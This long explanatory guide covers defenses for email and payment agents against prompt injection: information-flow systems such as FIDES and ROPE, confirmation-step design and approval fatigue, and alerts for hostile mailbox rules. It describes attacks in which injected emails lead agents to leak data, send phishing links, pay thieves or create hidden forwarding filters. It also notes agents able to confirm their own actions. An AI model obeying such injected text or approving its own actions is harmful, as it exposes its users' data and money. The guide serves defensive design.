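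Labels on values also miss information that leaks through a choice. Suppose a plan is to email a client "yes" if the notes mention a delay and "no" otherwise. Both words are harmless, so either email passes the check. But if the quarantined model has also read private data, an injection can make its answer depend on that data, and the email then reveals one bit of it. Dongol proves that this leak exists in a model of CaMeL's normal mode. CaMeL's stricter mode also labels values with the conditions they depend on, which should close the leak, but Dongol leaves that for later work. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) also reports holes in CaMeL's defenses and finds that certain classes of task require any such system to relax its rules. The paper's own agent has so far run only on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

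The DeepMind researchers acknowledged another difficulty: users have to write and maintain the policies. Maya's one-sentence policy for email was easy enough to write, but she would need a policy for every tool that changes something, and she would have to keep the list of each file's readers up to date.

### FIDES and the yes-or-no question

Microsoft's FIDES lets the agent change its plan as it works. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a form of information-flow control, which means labeling data and checking the labels wherever the data goes. FIDES labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and lists who may read it.

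When the agent combines data, the result takes the stricter label. It is trusted only if every input was trusted, and its readers are the people who may read every input:

readers(summary) = readers(brief) ∩ readers(budget)

If Maya, Tom and Bob may read the brief, and Maya, her accountant and Tom may read the budget, only Maya and Tom may receive a summary of both.

Two policies then apply to tool calls. The first allows an action with real consequences only if the model decided on it without seeing untrusted text. The second allows data to go only to people who are allowed to read it. For a tool that sends data out, satisfying either policy can be enough.

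FIDES hides untrusted text behind variable names, as CaMeL does, but unlike CaMeL it lets the planning model open a variable when it needs to. Opening one marks the model's whole context as untrusted, and from then on the first policy blocks consequential actions.

The most useful addition is a way to learn a little without opening the variable. Suppose Maya asks the agent to check her last three emails and put any meeting request in her calendar. The agent could proceed like this:

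1. It fetches the emails, which stay hidden from the planning model.
2. A quarantined model answers whether they contain a meeting request, and the software accepts only "yes" or "no".
3. The planning model looks at that answer. If it is "yes", the quarantined model extracts the date, time and guests into another hidden variable.
4. The planning model creates the event from that variable without seeing what is in it.

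An attacker can change the answer from "no" to "yes", but one bit is too little to carry an instruction, so the policy can treat the answer as safe to act on. The attacker can still choose the event's details, so Maya would want a separate rule on guests. A quarantined model can also write a bad summary. An email might cause it to leave out everything else in the inbox, and no label would show the omission.

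Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo in 2025, without the yes-or-no feature. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either one, after the researchers had examined the benchmark's verdicts by hand. The policies therefore provide the security, and the hidden variables recover some of the work that the policies would otherwise block:

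| Tasks completed, no attack | Email, calendar and files | Travel | Banking | Team chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES did worse than the basic agent on travel tasks because the policies affected few of them and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. GPT-4o and o1 are old models, so current ones would probably complete more. No model can complete tasks that the policies forbid, such as following payment instructions in a file that a stranger could have written.

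The comparison with an unprotected agent is also a little unfair, because few people would let such an agent make payments without approving each one. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, so they counted how many AgentDojo tasks an agent could finish without asking anybody. Using the o3-mini model, a basic agent that needed approval for every consequential action finished 24.3%, FIDES finished 50.1%, and their own agent, Prudentia, finished 59.1%. Prudentia runs on top of FIDES, and its planning model has access to the policies, so it avoids opening variables it doesn't need.

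Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a whole email. If the email lists ten jobs, the user answers once instead of ten times, but also vouches for any text in the email that they can't see.

### ROPE: a different rule for each request

Many tests make these systems look better than they would be in daily use. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 papers on attacks and defenses and found that most benchmarks use tasks whose prompt already contains everything the agent needs. A defense can score well on those tasks by ignoring what the agent reads, but real requests often depend on that content, as when Maya asks the agent to pay the amount in Tom's email.

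Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, published in August, tackle this by letting the request decide which sources count. If Maya writes "pay the account in Tom's email", a value from Tom's email is acceptable. If she types the account number herself, it isn't. ROPE works in three stages:

1. Before the agent reads anything, a model called the router reads Maya's request. For each sensitive detail, such as a payee, it chooses a rule on where the value may come from. The options include the request itself, a source that the request names, and Maya's own records, such as past payments.
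2. As the agent works, ordinary software records the origin of each text it reads. It relies on evidence that the text can't forge, such as a sender's address that the mail system has verified.
3. Before any action that changes something, ordinary software checks that each sensitive value appears in full in an accepted source.

The router never receives an attacker's text, and the final check uses no model, so rewording an injection can't change the check's result for a given value. The check catches an impostor who signs as Tom from another address, but not an attacker who has taken over Tom's mailbox.

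The main test used AgentDyn, a 2026 suite of tasks in which the agent has to adjust its plan as it goes. Three of ROPE's five authors helped create it. With GPT-4o-mini and no defense, the agent completed 46.7% of tasks, and 49.6% of attacks succeeded. With ROPE, it completed 36.7% of tasks, and 0.3% of attacks succeeded. With Progent, the gate with model-written rules, it completed only 6.7% of tasks, and with CaMeL it completed none. Across four models, ROPE kept attack success at 0.2% to 0.3%. An automated attacker that kept rewriting its injections against the running defense made almost no difference.

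Attack success depends on how well the router model performs. Claude Opus 4.8, the router in the main results, loosened two of the default rules. When Gemini 3 Flash replaced it, the router loosened 67, and attack success rose to 5.8%. Forbidding the router to loosen any default reduced attack success to zero with every router tested, but the agent then completed fewer tasks.

Ma and colleagues also examined each of the 51 attacks that succeeded across AgentDyn and AgentDojo. In 23, the agent's answer to its own user was harmful, such as a recommendation for the attacker's hotel. ROPE didn't stop these because it checks only tool calls. In 21, the agent sent bad content to a legitimate recipient. For example, one user asked the agent to send a summary of an article to a colleague, Alice, and the agent also sent her a phishing link from the article. ROPE allowed this because Alice was an approved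 recipient and it doesn't restrict the wording of a message. In the other seven, the user had left a sensitive value to be set entirely by content that an attacker could write.

ROPE's refusals can be just as frustrating. One user asked the agent to download an electricity bill and pay it. ROPE refused the payment because the payee's account number appeared only in the bill, which it treats as untrusted. Maya would have the same trouble with the first invoice from a new supplier, though her payment history could confirm the account of a supplier she has paid before.

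### Conflux: everyone who influenced the action must be allowed to take it

In an organization, the people whose text an agent reads often have permissions of their own. *Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, November 2026) uses those permissions instead of trust labels. It allows an action only if every person whose information influenced it could have taken that action themselves.

In the paper's example, Ava asks an agent to update a customer record with the status given in Ben's report. Both people have influenced the update, so the system allows it only if both have permission to edit that record. The system doesn't need to decide whether Ben's report contains an injection, because an injection couldn't make the agent do anything Ben lacked permission to do himself.

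Each additional author can only shrink the set of permitted actions, so the order of work matters. An agent that opens an outsider's document first may lose the right to finish Ava's job. It can instead finish the job before opening the document, or read the document in a separate branch that doesn't affect the rest of the work. Conflux includes a planner that looks for such an order.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that no action can bypass this rule, as long as the system records everyone who influenced the action and checks current permissions when it runs. Complete records are hard to keep. If Ava copies an outsider's text into a new document and the system lists only Ava as the author, the record omits the outsider's influence.

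The approach is much less useful for one person's mailbox. The strangers who write to Maya have no permissions in her account, so after reading one of their emails the agent couldn't take any action that the rule covers, just as with the fence. The theorem also leaves out sending messages, the action that matters most for an email agent. Conflux handles messages through separate rules on visibility and consent. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt make no claim about how many tasks an agent could still complete. Their AgentDojo runs only read data, so they don't test the rule on actions that change anything.

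## Designing confirmation steps that people can use

Many of these defenses rely on Maya to confirm an action. Her rules hold every payment until she approves it, and CaMeL pauses for confirmation when a recipient's address came from an untrusted source. A useful confirmation establishes that the account's owner approved the exact action after seeing its real effect.

Products often don't require a person to approve the specific message being sent. In some, the model can confirm the action itself. In others, a person approves sending in general, or approves a sentence the agent wrote about what it plans to do.

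### Approving a tool or approving a call

Dongol uses two small examples to show why approving a tool is unsafe. In both, an agent reads an email, receives a reply that its user has approved, and sends that reply. The agent's memory also holds private data that the task never needs to send. An attacker emails the model an instruction to send this data, and the model follows it after the user approves the reply but before the agent sends it.

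In the Tool Approval example, the user's approval permits the next email, whatever it contains. The injected email comes next, so it goes out with the private data. This uses up the approval, and the monitor then blocks the reply the user wanted.

In Call Approval, the user approves the exact arguments of the call. The monitor denies an injected email because it differs from the approved one, so the approval is still unused when the agent sends the real reply. Dongol proves that the attacker then receives only the approved replies. The proof covers every injection that tries to send a message, as long as the model eventually stops following injections.

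An attacker who can time the replies can still learn a little. If the private data happens to be identical to the approved reply, the injected call matches the approval, so the monitor allows it and the reply leaves one step early. The attacker can therefore tell from the timing whether the two texts are the same. This hardly matters for an account number, which a reply would almost never match, but a secret with only two possible values is more exposed.

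Dongol describes tool approval as a budget of one action that an injection can use first. The daily limits in Maya's table have the same weakness, because an injected message can use part of the allowance. The limits cap the damage but don't show that she wanted any particular email sent.

The gate has to save the exact call that Maya approves and run that saved copy. If it tells the model to go ahead instead, the model may write a different email. The gate should also store the contents of each attachment, because the agent could replace a file after Maya has approved its name. Any change to the action requires a new approval request.

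### A payment rule that already does this

European payment law has required something similar for years. Under PSD2, the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a customer paying online usually has to authenticate with two independent elements, such as a phone and a fingerprint. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) adds a requirement known as dynamic linking:

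- The bank or other payment provider makes the payer aware of the amount and the payee.
- Authentication produces a code that is specific to that amount and payee.
- Any change to either one makes the code invalid.

The provider must not accept a code more than once. It must also protect the details on the payer's screen from tampering, so that malware can't display a payment of €80 while the bank processes one of €800.

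An email gate can apply the same principle to the recipients, text and attachments. It can also adapt the rule for batches, which lets a payer approve several payments together with a code that covers the total amount and the specified payees. Similarly, Maya could approve eight payment reminders at once, provided the gate fixed all the recipients and texts beforehand.

Dynamic linking ties the customer's approval to the payee and amount, which may both be correct even if Maya's agent orders cards with the wrong phone number or has them delivered to a stranger. EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, is developing a way for participants in a payment to see what the customer authorized an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). For now, Maya's own confirmation step would have to show her the item and the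 delivery address.

### Who answers a "confirm" call

Some mail interfaces have a confirmation step that the model can complete alone, like the `confirmed=true` flag in Considus's server. *Security for AI agents* describes another in Nylas's tools, which connect agents to mail and calendars. Nylas says an agent must call `confirm_send_message` before it can call `send_message`, to stop injected instructions from triggering unauthorized emails.

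But the agent makes both calls, and the guide doesn't describe any point where a person responds to the first. The app running these tools may pause and ask its user, but then the protection comes from the app. The guide's command-line example for sending an email uses the `--yes` option, which conventionally answers a program's confirmation question in advance.

The same ambiguity affects coding agents, because a product description may use "human approval" for two different kinds of checkpoint. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) distinguishes approval checkpoints that the surrounding software enforces from those that exist only in the agent's instructions.

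Maya can test her product by asking the agent to email a harmless attachment to her second address and ignoring the request for approval. If the email arrives anyway, the agent can send email without her approval.

### What the request shows

Untrusted content can color the wording of a request, a risk that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also raises, so the gate should build the request from the action itself. Suppose an impostor writes to Maya's agent as "Tom at the studio". The agent might ask her, "Tom needs the latest draft for his two o'clock meeting. Shall I send it?" A request built by the gate would look more like this:

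```
SEND AN EMAIL WITH AN ATTACHMENT?

To           tom.northlight@mail.example
             You have never written to this address.
Attachment   Harbor-draft-3.pdf, from Clients/Harbor
Text         "Hi Tom, here is the latest version."
Started by   Morning mail run
Read first   Email from tom.northlight@mail.example

[Approve once]     [Edit]     [Refuse]
Expires at 6 p.m. If you don't answer, nothing is sent.
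```

The full address matters because anyone can choose "Tom" as a display name. The attachment line shows Maya which client's work the agent would send, and she should be able to open the file from the request. For a payment, the same space would show the payee, the account, the amount and the delivery address.

The last two lines before the buttons show what prompted the action. The gate can determine that the morning run began on schedule and that the agent had opened this email, but this doesn't prove the email caused the reply. Maya at least learns that the request didn't begin with her. The gate should label anything it quotes from a message or file as quoted text, because an attacker can put a reassuring sentence in a subject line or filename.

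A confirmation request can be technically accurate and still be useless. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of mishaps with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 of them, the approval was uninformative because the prompt showed commands instead of their effects on files. For example, approving a command to run a setup script also approves whatever code the script contains. Maya would have the same trouble with "set link permission to public", but she could judge "anyone with this link can open 14 client contracts".

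*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a wrong argument in a later call. Maya can approve "File this week's invoices and pay the print shop" to settle what the agent is trying to do, but she still has to see the payee and amount before it pays.

An edit button is also useful. The *Singapore Consensus* describes how Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand an action back to a person, who can change its details before it runs. If Maya replaces the impostor's address with Tom's real one, the gate should approve the edited email and discard the original.

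### Where it appears and when it expires

Like an alert, the confirmation request and the user's answer should travel out-of-band. A notification on Maya's phone works if the agent can't control the phone or read its notifications. An emailed approval link doesn't work, and neither does a button the agent can click. Dongol's proof assumes that the attacker can't write to the source of the approval.

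The channel also has to establish who answered. An unlocked phone may be enough for routine emails. For payments, the gate can require a fingerprint or passkey so that someone else who picks up the phone can't approve them.

If Maya doesn't answer a confirmation request, the agent shouldn't take the action. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls asking only after an irreversible act "notification rather than control". Treating silence as consent has much the same result, because if a request arrived while she slept, the agent would act before she saw it.

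An email awaiting Maya's approval can remain a draft until she has time to look at it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends drafts, dry runs and other reversible forms of an action wherever the task allows them. A request to approve a payment should expire sooner, perhaps after 15 minutes, because the price or the contents of the basket may change. These time limits are a matter of judgment. Once Maya approves an action, her approval also needs a deadline, or the agent could use it days later, after she has made other arrangements.

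The gate should also record refusals. An agent that receives an error may try again, and Maya might eventually press "approve" to stop the notifications. The payment regulation allows at most five consecutive failed authentication attempts within a given period before the provider blocks further ones. Maya's gate could reject repeats of a refused action for the rest of the day and notify her once that it is doing so.

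### Approval once or always

Choosing "always" turns an approval into a rule, so Maya needs to consider it as carefully as a rule in her table. "Always send the weekly status report to this client" is narrow enough to be reasonable, but "Always allow sending" removes the confirmation step for every email.

People tend to choose broad rules. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users of its coding agent, Claude Code, had written a standing rule for operating-system commands as of June 2026. Nearly all of these rules allowed any command or something practically equivalent. Across all users, 62% had either switched off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for such commands. In the study of file mishaps, 80 reports involved automatic approval, and users said they accepted the risk because a session could otherwise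 involve hundreds of prompts.

European payment rules offer a more careful model. A bank may skip strong authentication for payments to anyone on the customer's trusted list, but the customer must pass strong authentication to create or change that list. The bank may also skip it for later payments in a recurring series with the same amount and payee, and for remote payments of up to €30 if it caps either their total at €100 or their number at five in a row since the last strong authentication.

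Maya's "always" button should therefore specify the recipient, the type of action and a limit. The gate should show her the resulting rule before saving it and let her revoke it later. Creating the rule should take more effort than approving one action.

EU lawmakers are working out how standing permission applies to purchases by agents. A merchant can sometimes charge a customer without fresh authentication, as with a subscription whose price varies. Berryman (2026), in *An agent's purchase is not an MIT*, argues that a purchase the customer asked an agent to make doesn't qualify, because the customer initiated it. The argument relies on a draft of PSD2's successor that isn't yet law. The Council of the EU adopted its position on the draft on October 29, 2026. Berryman says the customer could still give the merchant a standing mandate under the draft, which is narrower than giving an agent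 general permission to shop.

A model that interprets a user's approvals can treat a one-time approval as covering other actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model that decides whether the user has authorized an action. On 52 real cases in which the agent had overreached, the model missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as consent. A gate that allows only the exact call the user approved can't make this error.

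### How people respond to repeated prompts

Evidence that people overlook permission requests predates AI agents. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) studied the screen that once listed an Android app's permissions before installation. They surveyed 308 Android users online, and interviewed and observed another 25 people in a laboratory as they installed apps on their own phones. In both studies, 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions. In the laboratory, 42% didn't know the permissions existed.

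The survey also asked each person three questions, drawn at random from a set of 11, about what particular permissions allowed an app to do. Only 3% answered all three correctly. However, 20% of the laboratory participants could describe a specific occasion when permission warnings had led them to cancel an installation.

The old Android permission screen listed abstract powers that the user had to accept or reject as a whole. A request to send one file to one person is easier to understand. Earlier research on browser warnings, which Felt and colleagues review, recommended removing jargon and making severe warnings look different from mild ones. Both recommendations apply to confirmation steps for email agents, where a request involving a new payee should look different from a request to send a meeting reply.

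Agents also ask for confirmation repeatedly, and people who answer many prompts stop reading them closely, which researchers call approval fatigue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes two other causes of careless approval. People tend to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and they are more likely to agree with a decision they see before forming their own.

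Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August 2026 it reported 97%. These rates don't prove that users were careless, since a careful person would also approve nearly everything if nearly every command were safe. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented. They were evidently willing to refuse, although they may have rejected many plans because they preferred another approach rather than for security reasons.

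An experiment that Anthropic commissioned provides more direct evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

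The decline fits approval fatigue, though testers who clicked quickly may also have reached 50 prompts sooner. The 17% is arguably more worrying, because it means about five in six people approved the command while still fresh, and showing fewer prompts wouldn't have helped most of them. People may have been more relaxed in the test environment than they would be with their own files, and Anthropic published the results to support replacing these prompts with an automated reviewer, so the size of the effect needs an independent check.

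Active supervision can fail too. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed 36 people overseeing agents that wrote code. The participants ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, even though their success at finding defects varied substantially. Longer explanations from the agent may not solve this. In a survey of software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 42.1% said they sometimes skimped on reviewing an agent's reasoning because of lack of time, fatigue or too much information.

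Supervising an agent can still help people avoid manipulation. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports tests of people on web pages designed to manipulate them, for example with hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the trick when they supervised an agent. But they also focused on the path the agent had chosen and noticed less of the surrounding page. Someone approving a reply to "Tom" may likewise check its wording without considering whether Tom sent the original email.

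Most of this evidence comes from software work. Maya knows her clients better than many programmers know an unfamiliar command, so she might do better than the paid testers, but she would still have to look at the address.

### Two hundred requests or six

Suppose Maya's agent takes 200 actions a day, including opening messages, applying labels and saving files. If she took 5 seconds to approve each one, she would spend about 17 minutes a day on approvals, and still wouldn't have enough time to check an address and open an attachment before approving an action.

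If a user's rules let routine actions, such as adding a label, run without confirmation and hold only six risky ones for her approval, she could spend 20 seconds on each and finish in 2 minutes. In this illustrative example, she would give each risky action four times as much attention as she would if she had to confirm every action, and spend less than an eighth of the time overall.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this trade-off with 125 coding actions and a reviewer who tires. The reviewer's reliability *r* after *n* requests is:

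r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

*C* is the number of requests that the reviewer can handle before tiring. If *C* is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th request, 80% at the 35th and 20% from the 65th onward. If Maya followed this formula, she would catch a dangerous action placed at random among 200 requests about 38% of the time, and one placed among six requests every time.

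Turan then varied how many actions the gate sent to the reviewer:

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed when asking about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Past a certain point, asking for confirmation more often made the system less safe. Turan acknowledges that this result follows largely from the assumed fatigue curve, and no human reviewers took part. The formula also assumes that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes, which Anthropic's experiment contradicts. The high optimal shares shouldn't guide Maya either, because Turan chose difficult cases. Of the 125 actions, 83 needed approval or blocking, while almost everything in Maya's mailbox is harmless.

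An attacker can exploit a user's fatigue by burying one malicious action among many routine ones. In Turan's simulation, a gate that required approval for 88% of routine actions let the malicious one through 40% of the time after 50 routine actions. A gate that required approval for 26% let none through until there were about 100 routine actions. If someone sends Maya's agent 60 meeting requests that each need approval, her gate should stop prompting her after a set number, hold the remaining actions, and send her one notice about the unusual volume.

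### What Maya loses when the gate asks less

Nobody checks an action that runs without a confirmation request. Maya's agent might accept a meeting for a time when she had planned to be at the dentist, and she would find out from the client. Under her rules, this risk is acceptable for a short reply to a known address, but the rules also have to be correct. If she mistakenly lists a shared folder as private, the agent can save a contract there without asking her.

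Maya also becomes less familiar with what the agent does. Anthropic's measurements of deployed agents, which the *Singapore Consensus* cites, suggest that experienced users approve more automatically but also interrupt more often. They can interrupt only if they can see what the agent is doing. A short list each evening of what the agent did without asking would let her notice a bad pattern and change a rule, but it would come too late to stop anything the agent had already sent.

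Asking for confirmation more often can save time. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 people worked with an agent on multi-step tasks. Confirming at intermediate points cut completion time by 13.54% compared with leaving confirmation to the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. Catching a mistake early keeps it from spoiling later steps. If Maya's agent is ordering business cards, it can save work by asking her to check the design before it fills in the delivery form. It would then show her the final price and address in one last request before paying.

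### Deceptions that a careful person would still approve

A confirmation can show Maya that an address is new, but not that a thief is writing from Tom's real mailbox. The thief's request for the latest draft would come from an address she has used for years, within a genuine conversation. She could read every line of the request and reasonably approve it.

The same applies when a supplier appears to have changed banks. Maya sees the correct invoice, amount and supplier's name, and approves a payment to a thief's account. Dynamic linking works as intended here, because she agreed to exactly that payee and amount. Berryman (2026) notes in *The monitoring you have to prove* that a passed payment challenge proves only that the customer answered it. Under a draft of the EU's new payment rules, a card issuer would have to refund the payment if it couldn't show that its fraud monitoring had run,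 even if the customer had passed the challenge.

The reform also includes measures against deception that go beyond authentication. According to Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, it extends checks that a payee's name matches the account number before a transfer, and entitles consumers to a refund in some cases where a fraudster impersonates their payment provider. A name check could expose the false supplier if the thief's account is in another name, but it wouldn't help with the draft sent to Tom's stolen mailbox.

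Maya's gate can supply some of the missing evidence by comparing the action with her own records. For example, it can display "This account number differs from the one you used for the last three payments," which gives her a reason to pause that isn't in the invoice. For a changed bank account or an unexpected request for confidential work, she should call the supposed sender on a number she had before the email arrived, and leave the action on hold until someone she recognizes answers.

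## Alerts on changed forwarding, permissions and standing instructions

A forwarding rule affects every email that arrives after someone creates it, whereas Maya's confirmation of a payment covers only that payment. If she receives 40 emails a day and a misled agent sets her mailbox to forward them to a stranger, the stranger will have 1,200 of them within a month without having to fool the agent again.

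Maya's gate checks the tool call that creates the forwarding rule, but it can't limit the damage once the rule exists. The mail provider then does the forwarding, so the limit of three messages a day to new addresses never applies. Ending the agent's session or revoking its token doesn't remove the rule. To catch a persistent change, Maya needs a control that checks the state of the account, regardless of who changed it.

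Her table already blocks the agent from changing any setting. But a thief with her mail token or an agent in a signed-in browser can bypass that block, so she still needs alerts when settings change.

### How thieves use mailbox rules

Criminals abused mailbox rules long before agents could read mail. In one common form of business email fraud, a thief gets into a supplier's mailbox, reads the correspondence until a large invoice is due, and then sends the customer new bank details. A forwarding rule lets the thief keep reading the mail after losing access to the account. A second rule can hide the customer's questions about the change from the supplier.

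The nonprofit MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a public catalog of techniques that attackers have used. According to its entry on forwarding rules, *Email Collection* (2020), these rules can preserve an attacker's access to a victim's mail even after an administrator resets the stolen credentials. The entry lists five groups that have used the technique. One of them, LAPSUS$, created a rule that sent all of an organization's incoming and outgoing mail to a newly created account. Another, Scattered Spider, redirected the emails that warned users of suspicious activity on their accounts.

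ATT&CK has a separate entry for rules that hide mail. According to its description, reproduced by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, attackers use these rules to delete or move security alerts and replies to phishing emails they have sent from the account. The rules commonly match words such as "suspicious", "phish" and "hack".

A rule that hides mail doesn't need an outside address, so a check that covers only mail leaving the account will miss it. Such a rule can also look harmless. If Maya asks her agent to tidy her inbox, the agent might reasonably create a filter that archives newsletters. A filter that archives her bank's warnings would differ only in the sender's address.

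### The settings to watch

These settings matter most for a Gmail account and the files that go with it:

| Setting | What a hostile change gives the attacker | Can the agent make it with a Gmail token? |
|---|---|---|
| Forwarding address | A copy of all new mail | No, only in a browser |
| Filter | A way to hide warnings, or to forward selected mail to an address already set up for forwarding | Yes, with `gmail.settings.basic` |
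| Delegate | A second person who can read, send and delete mail | No, only in a browser |
| Recovery email or phone | A way to reset the password | No, only in a browser |
| Connected app | A new token that may work for months | No, someone has to approve a consent screen |
| App password | An extra password that lets a mail program sign in without the second factor | No, only in a browser |
| File sharing | Access to a file for anyone who has the link | No, but a file storage token may permit it |

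Google doesn't let ordinary apps use `gmail.settings.sharing`, the scope for forwarding and delegates. The other Gmail scopes don't cover recovery details or app passwords.

Google's *Manage Gmail filters* explains that an app can create filters that archive messages, mark them as read, send them to the trash or forward them to a verified address. An agent with `gmail.settings.basic` therefore can't add a new forwarding address, but it can forward mail to an existing one. If Maya once verified a former business partner's address so that Gmail could forward him mail about a shared project, a misled agent could create a filter that sends him every message from her bank. She should delete forwarding addresses she no longer uses, because an unused one looks harmless on the settings page.

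Outlook offers less protection on this route, because `MailboxSettings.ReadWrite` also covers forwarding rules. An agent in a browser can attempt every change in the table on either service, which is another reason to keep that browser signed out of Maya's mail and account pages.

### What Google does when a setting changes

Google responds to these changes in several ways, most of them designed to stop someone who has stolen a password.

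An email provider may ask the user to prove their identity when a sensitive setting is changed. In 2022 Google added a "Verify it's you" prompt to Workspace accounts, which asks for a second factor when a sensitive change comes from a session Google considers risky (*Stronger protection for sensitive account actions*, 2022). These changes include giving an app access to data, turning off two-step verification and altering the recovery email or phone, according to ITPro's *Google adds stronger safeguards for Workspace accounts*, and each challenge is recorded in the administrator's audit log. In 2023 Google extended the prompt to creating or editing filters, adding forwarding addresses and turning on IMAP, an older way for mail programs to connect (*Stronger protections for sensitive Gmail actions*, 2023).

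A thief signing in from an unfamiliar place may well trigger this prompt. But an agent working in Maya's own browser uses her computer, her connection and a session Google has already accepted, so Google may not detect anything unusual. The prompt is useful if it does appear and the agent can't read the code.

Gmail also requires confirmation from the new address before it starts forwarding mail. Someone has to click a link that Google sends there, according to Google's *Automatically forward Gmail messages to another account*. This catches mistyped addresses and keeps people from flooding a stranger with mail. It doesn't stop an attacker who controls the new address and can click the link, because the click doesn't show that Maya agreed to the forwarding.

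Delegation has the same weakness. According to Google's *Delegate and collaborate on email*, a new delegate has a week to accept the invitation, and the change can then take up to 24 hours to go into effect. Only this delay helps Maya, and only if she learns of the invitation before it ends.

Workplace accounts can sometimes set up forwarding or delegation without the recipient's consent. According to Google's *Managing Forwarding*, an address in the same domain as the account can receive forwarded mail without verification. This is convenient for colleagues, but it also helps an attacker who has taken over one colleague's mailbox and wants copies of another's mail. According to Google's *Manage delegates*, when an organization's own software assigns a delegate, Google adds the delegate immediately, without sending a verification email.

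Gmail shows the owner a notice for the first week after forwarding begins. Someone who opens Gmail every day would probably see it, but Maya increasingly reads her agent's morning summary instead. She could easily miss the notice before it disappears, and the forwarding would continue. Google advises anyone who sees the notice unexpectedly to change their password immediately and then turn off forwarding. If a misled agent created the rule, the important step is turning off forwarding.

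Recovery details are better protected. According to Google's *Set up recovery options*, a new recovery phone number may take up to seven days to take effect. For seven days after a change, Google may also send codes to the previous phone or email, which gives the real owner a way back in. Such a delay would have helped on Instagram, where attackers who misled Meta's support agent could link a new email address and reset the password within minutes.

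Google also sends warnings about suspicious activity to the recovery email. If Maya uses a second mailbox as her recovery address and never connects it to the agent, the warnings already reach her out-of-band. The recovery address is also a target, because whoever changes it may receive her warnings.

### What Microsoft does

Microsoft 365 relies more on administrators. It blocks automatic forwarding to outside addresses by default, and a built-in alert policy notifies administrators when someone creates a rule that forwards or redirects mail. Its mail service, Exchange Online, also logs each new or altered inbox rule. MITRE's *Detection Strategy for Email Hiding Rules* (2025) recommends searching these logs for rules that delete, move or hide mail, and comparing those rules with other mailbox activity.

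The log is important because the list of rules in Outlook may be incomplete. MITRE warns that an attacker can alter a forwarding rule's properties so that neither Outlook nor most Exchange administration tools display it.

Administrators can also stop people from creating rules in Outlook's web interface, but according to Red Canary's *Email hiding rule*, this doesn't stop them from creating rules through PowerShell, Microsoft's command-line tool. Similarly, if an agent's owner blocks a setting in the mail tool but leaves the browser signed in, the agent can still change the setting through the browser.

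For organizations with the right license, Microsoft's automated investigation can propose turning off external forwarding or delegation, and a member of the security team approves the step. Maya has no security team, so she has to build a simpler version of this process herself or find a product that includes it.

### Building an alert from a saved baseline

After Maya has checked her filters, forwarding addresses and shared links by hand, a small program can save a copy of them. It then reads the settings every hour and alerts her to any difference from the saved copy. When she confirms that a change was hers, the program updates the copy.

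The program has to run where the agent can't access it, with its own token and storage. If the agent could edit the baseline, it could add the attacker's forwarding address there too, and the comparison would show no difference.

The less often the program checks, the more mail can leave unnoticed. At 40 messages a day, a new forwarding rule could send out one or two messages before an hourly check detected it, or 280 before a weekly check did. Checks also miss a rule that someone creates and removes between them. A log of changes would show that rule, so an organization that has such a log should use it alongside the checks.

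Gmail's permissions are broader than this monitoring needs. The `gmail.readonly` scope lets a program view settings but also read every message in the mailbox, while `gmail.settings.basic` lets it change the settings it is supposed to watch. A simple program with no language model at least can't follow instructions in the mail it reads. Gmail's API doesn't expose recovery details or app passwords, so Maya has to check those herself on her account page, perhaps on the first of each month.

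The alert itself should go to her phone or to the second mailbox, where neither the agent nor a hostile filter can delete it. A useful alert describes the effect of the change in plain words:

```
NEW FILTER IN YOUR GMAIL

Applies to    All mail from your bank
Effect        Marks it as read and moves it to the trash
First seen    Today, 7:00 a.m.
At the time   Your agent's morning run was in progress

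[Undo]     [I made this change]
```

The last line of detail comes from the gate's log. Maya can use it to decide where to look first, but it doesn't prove that the agent created the filter.

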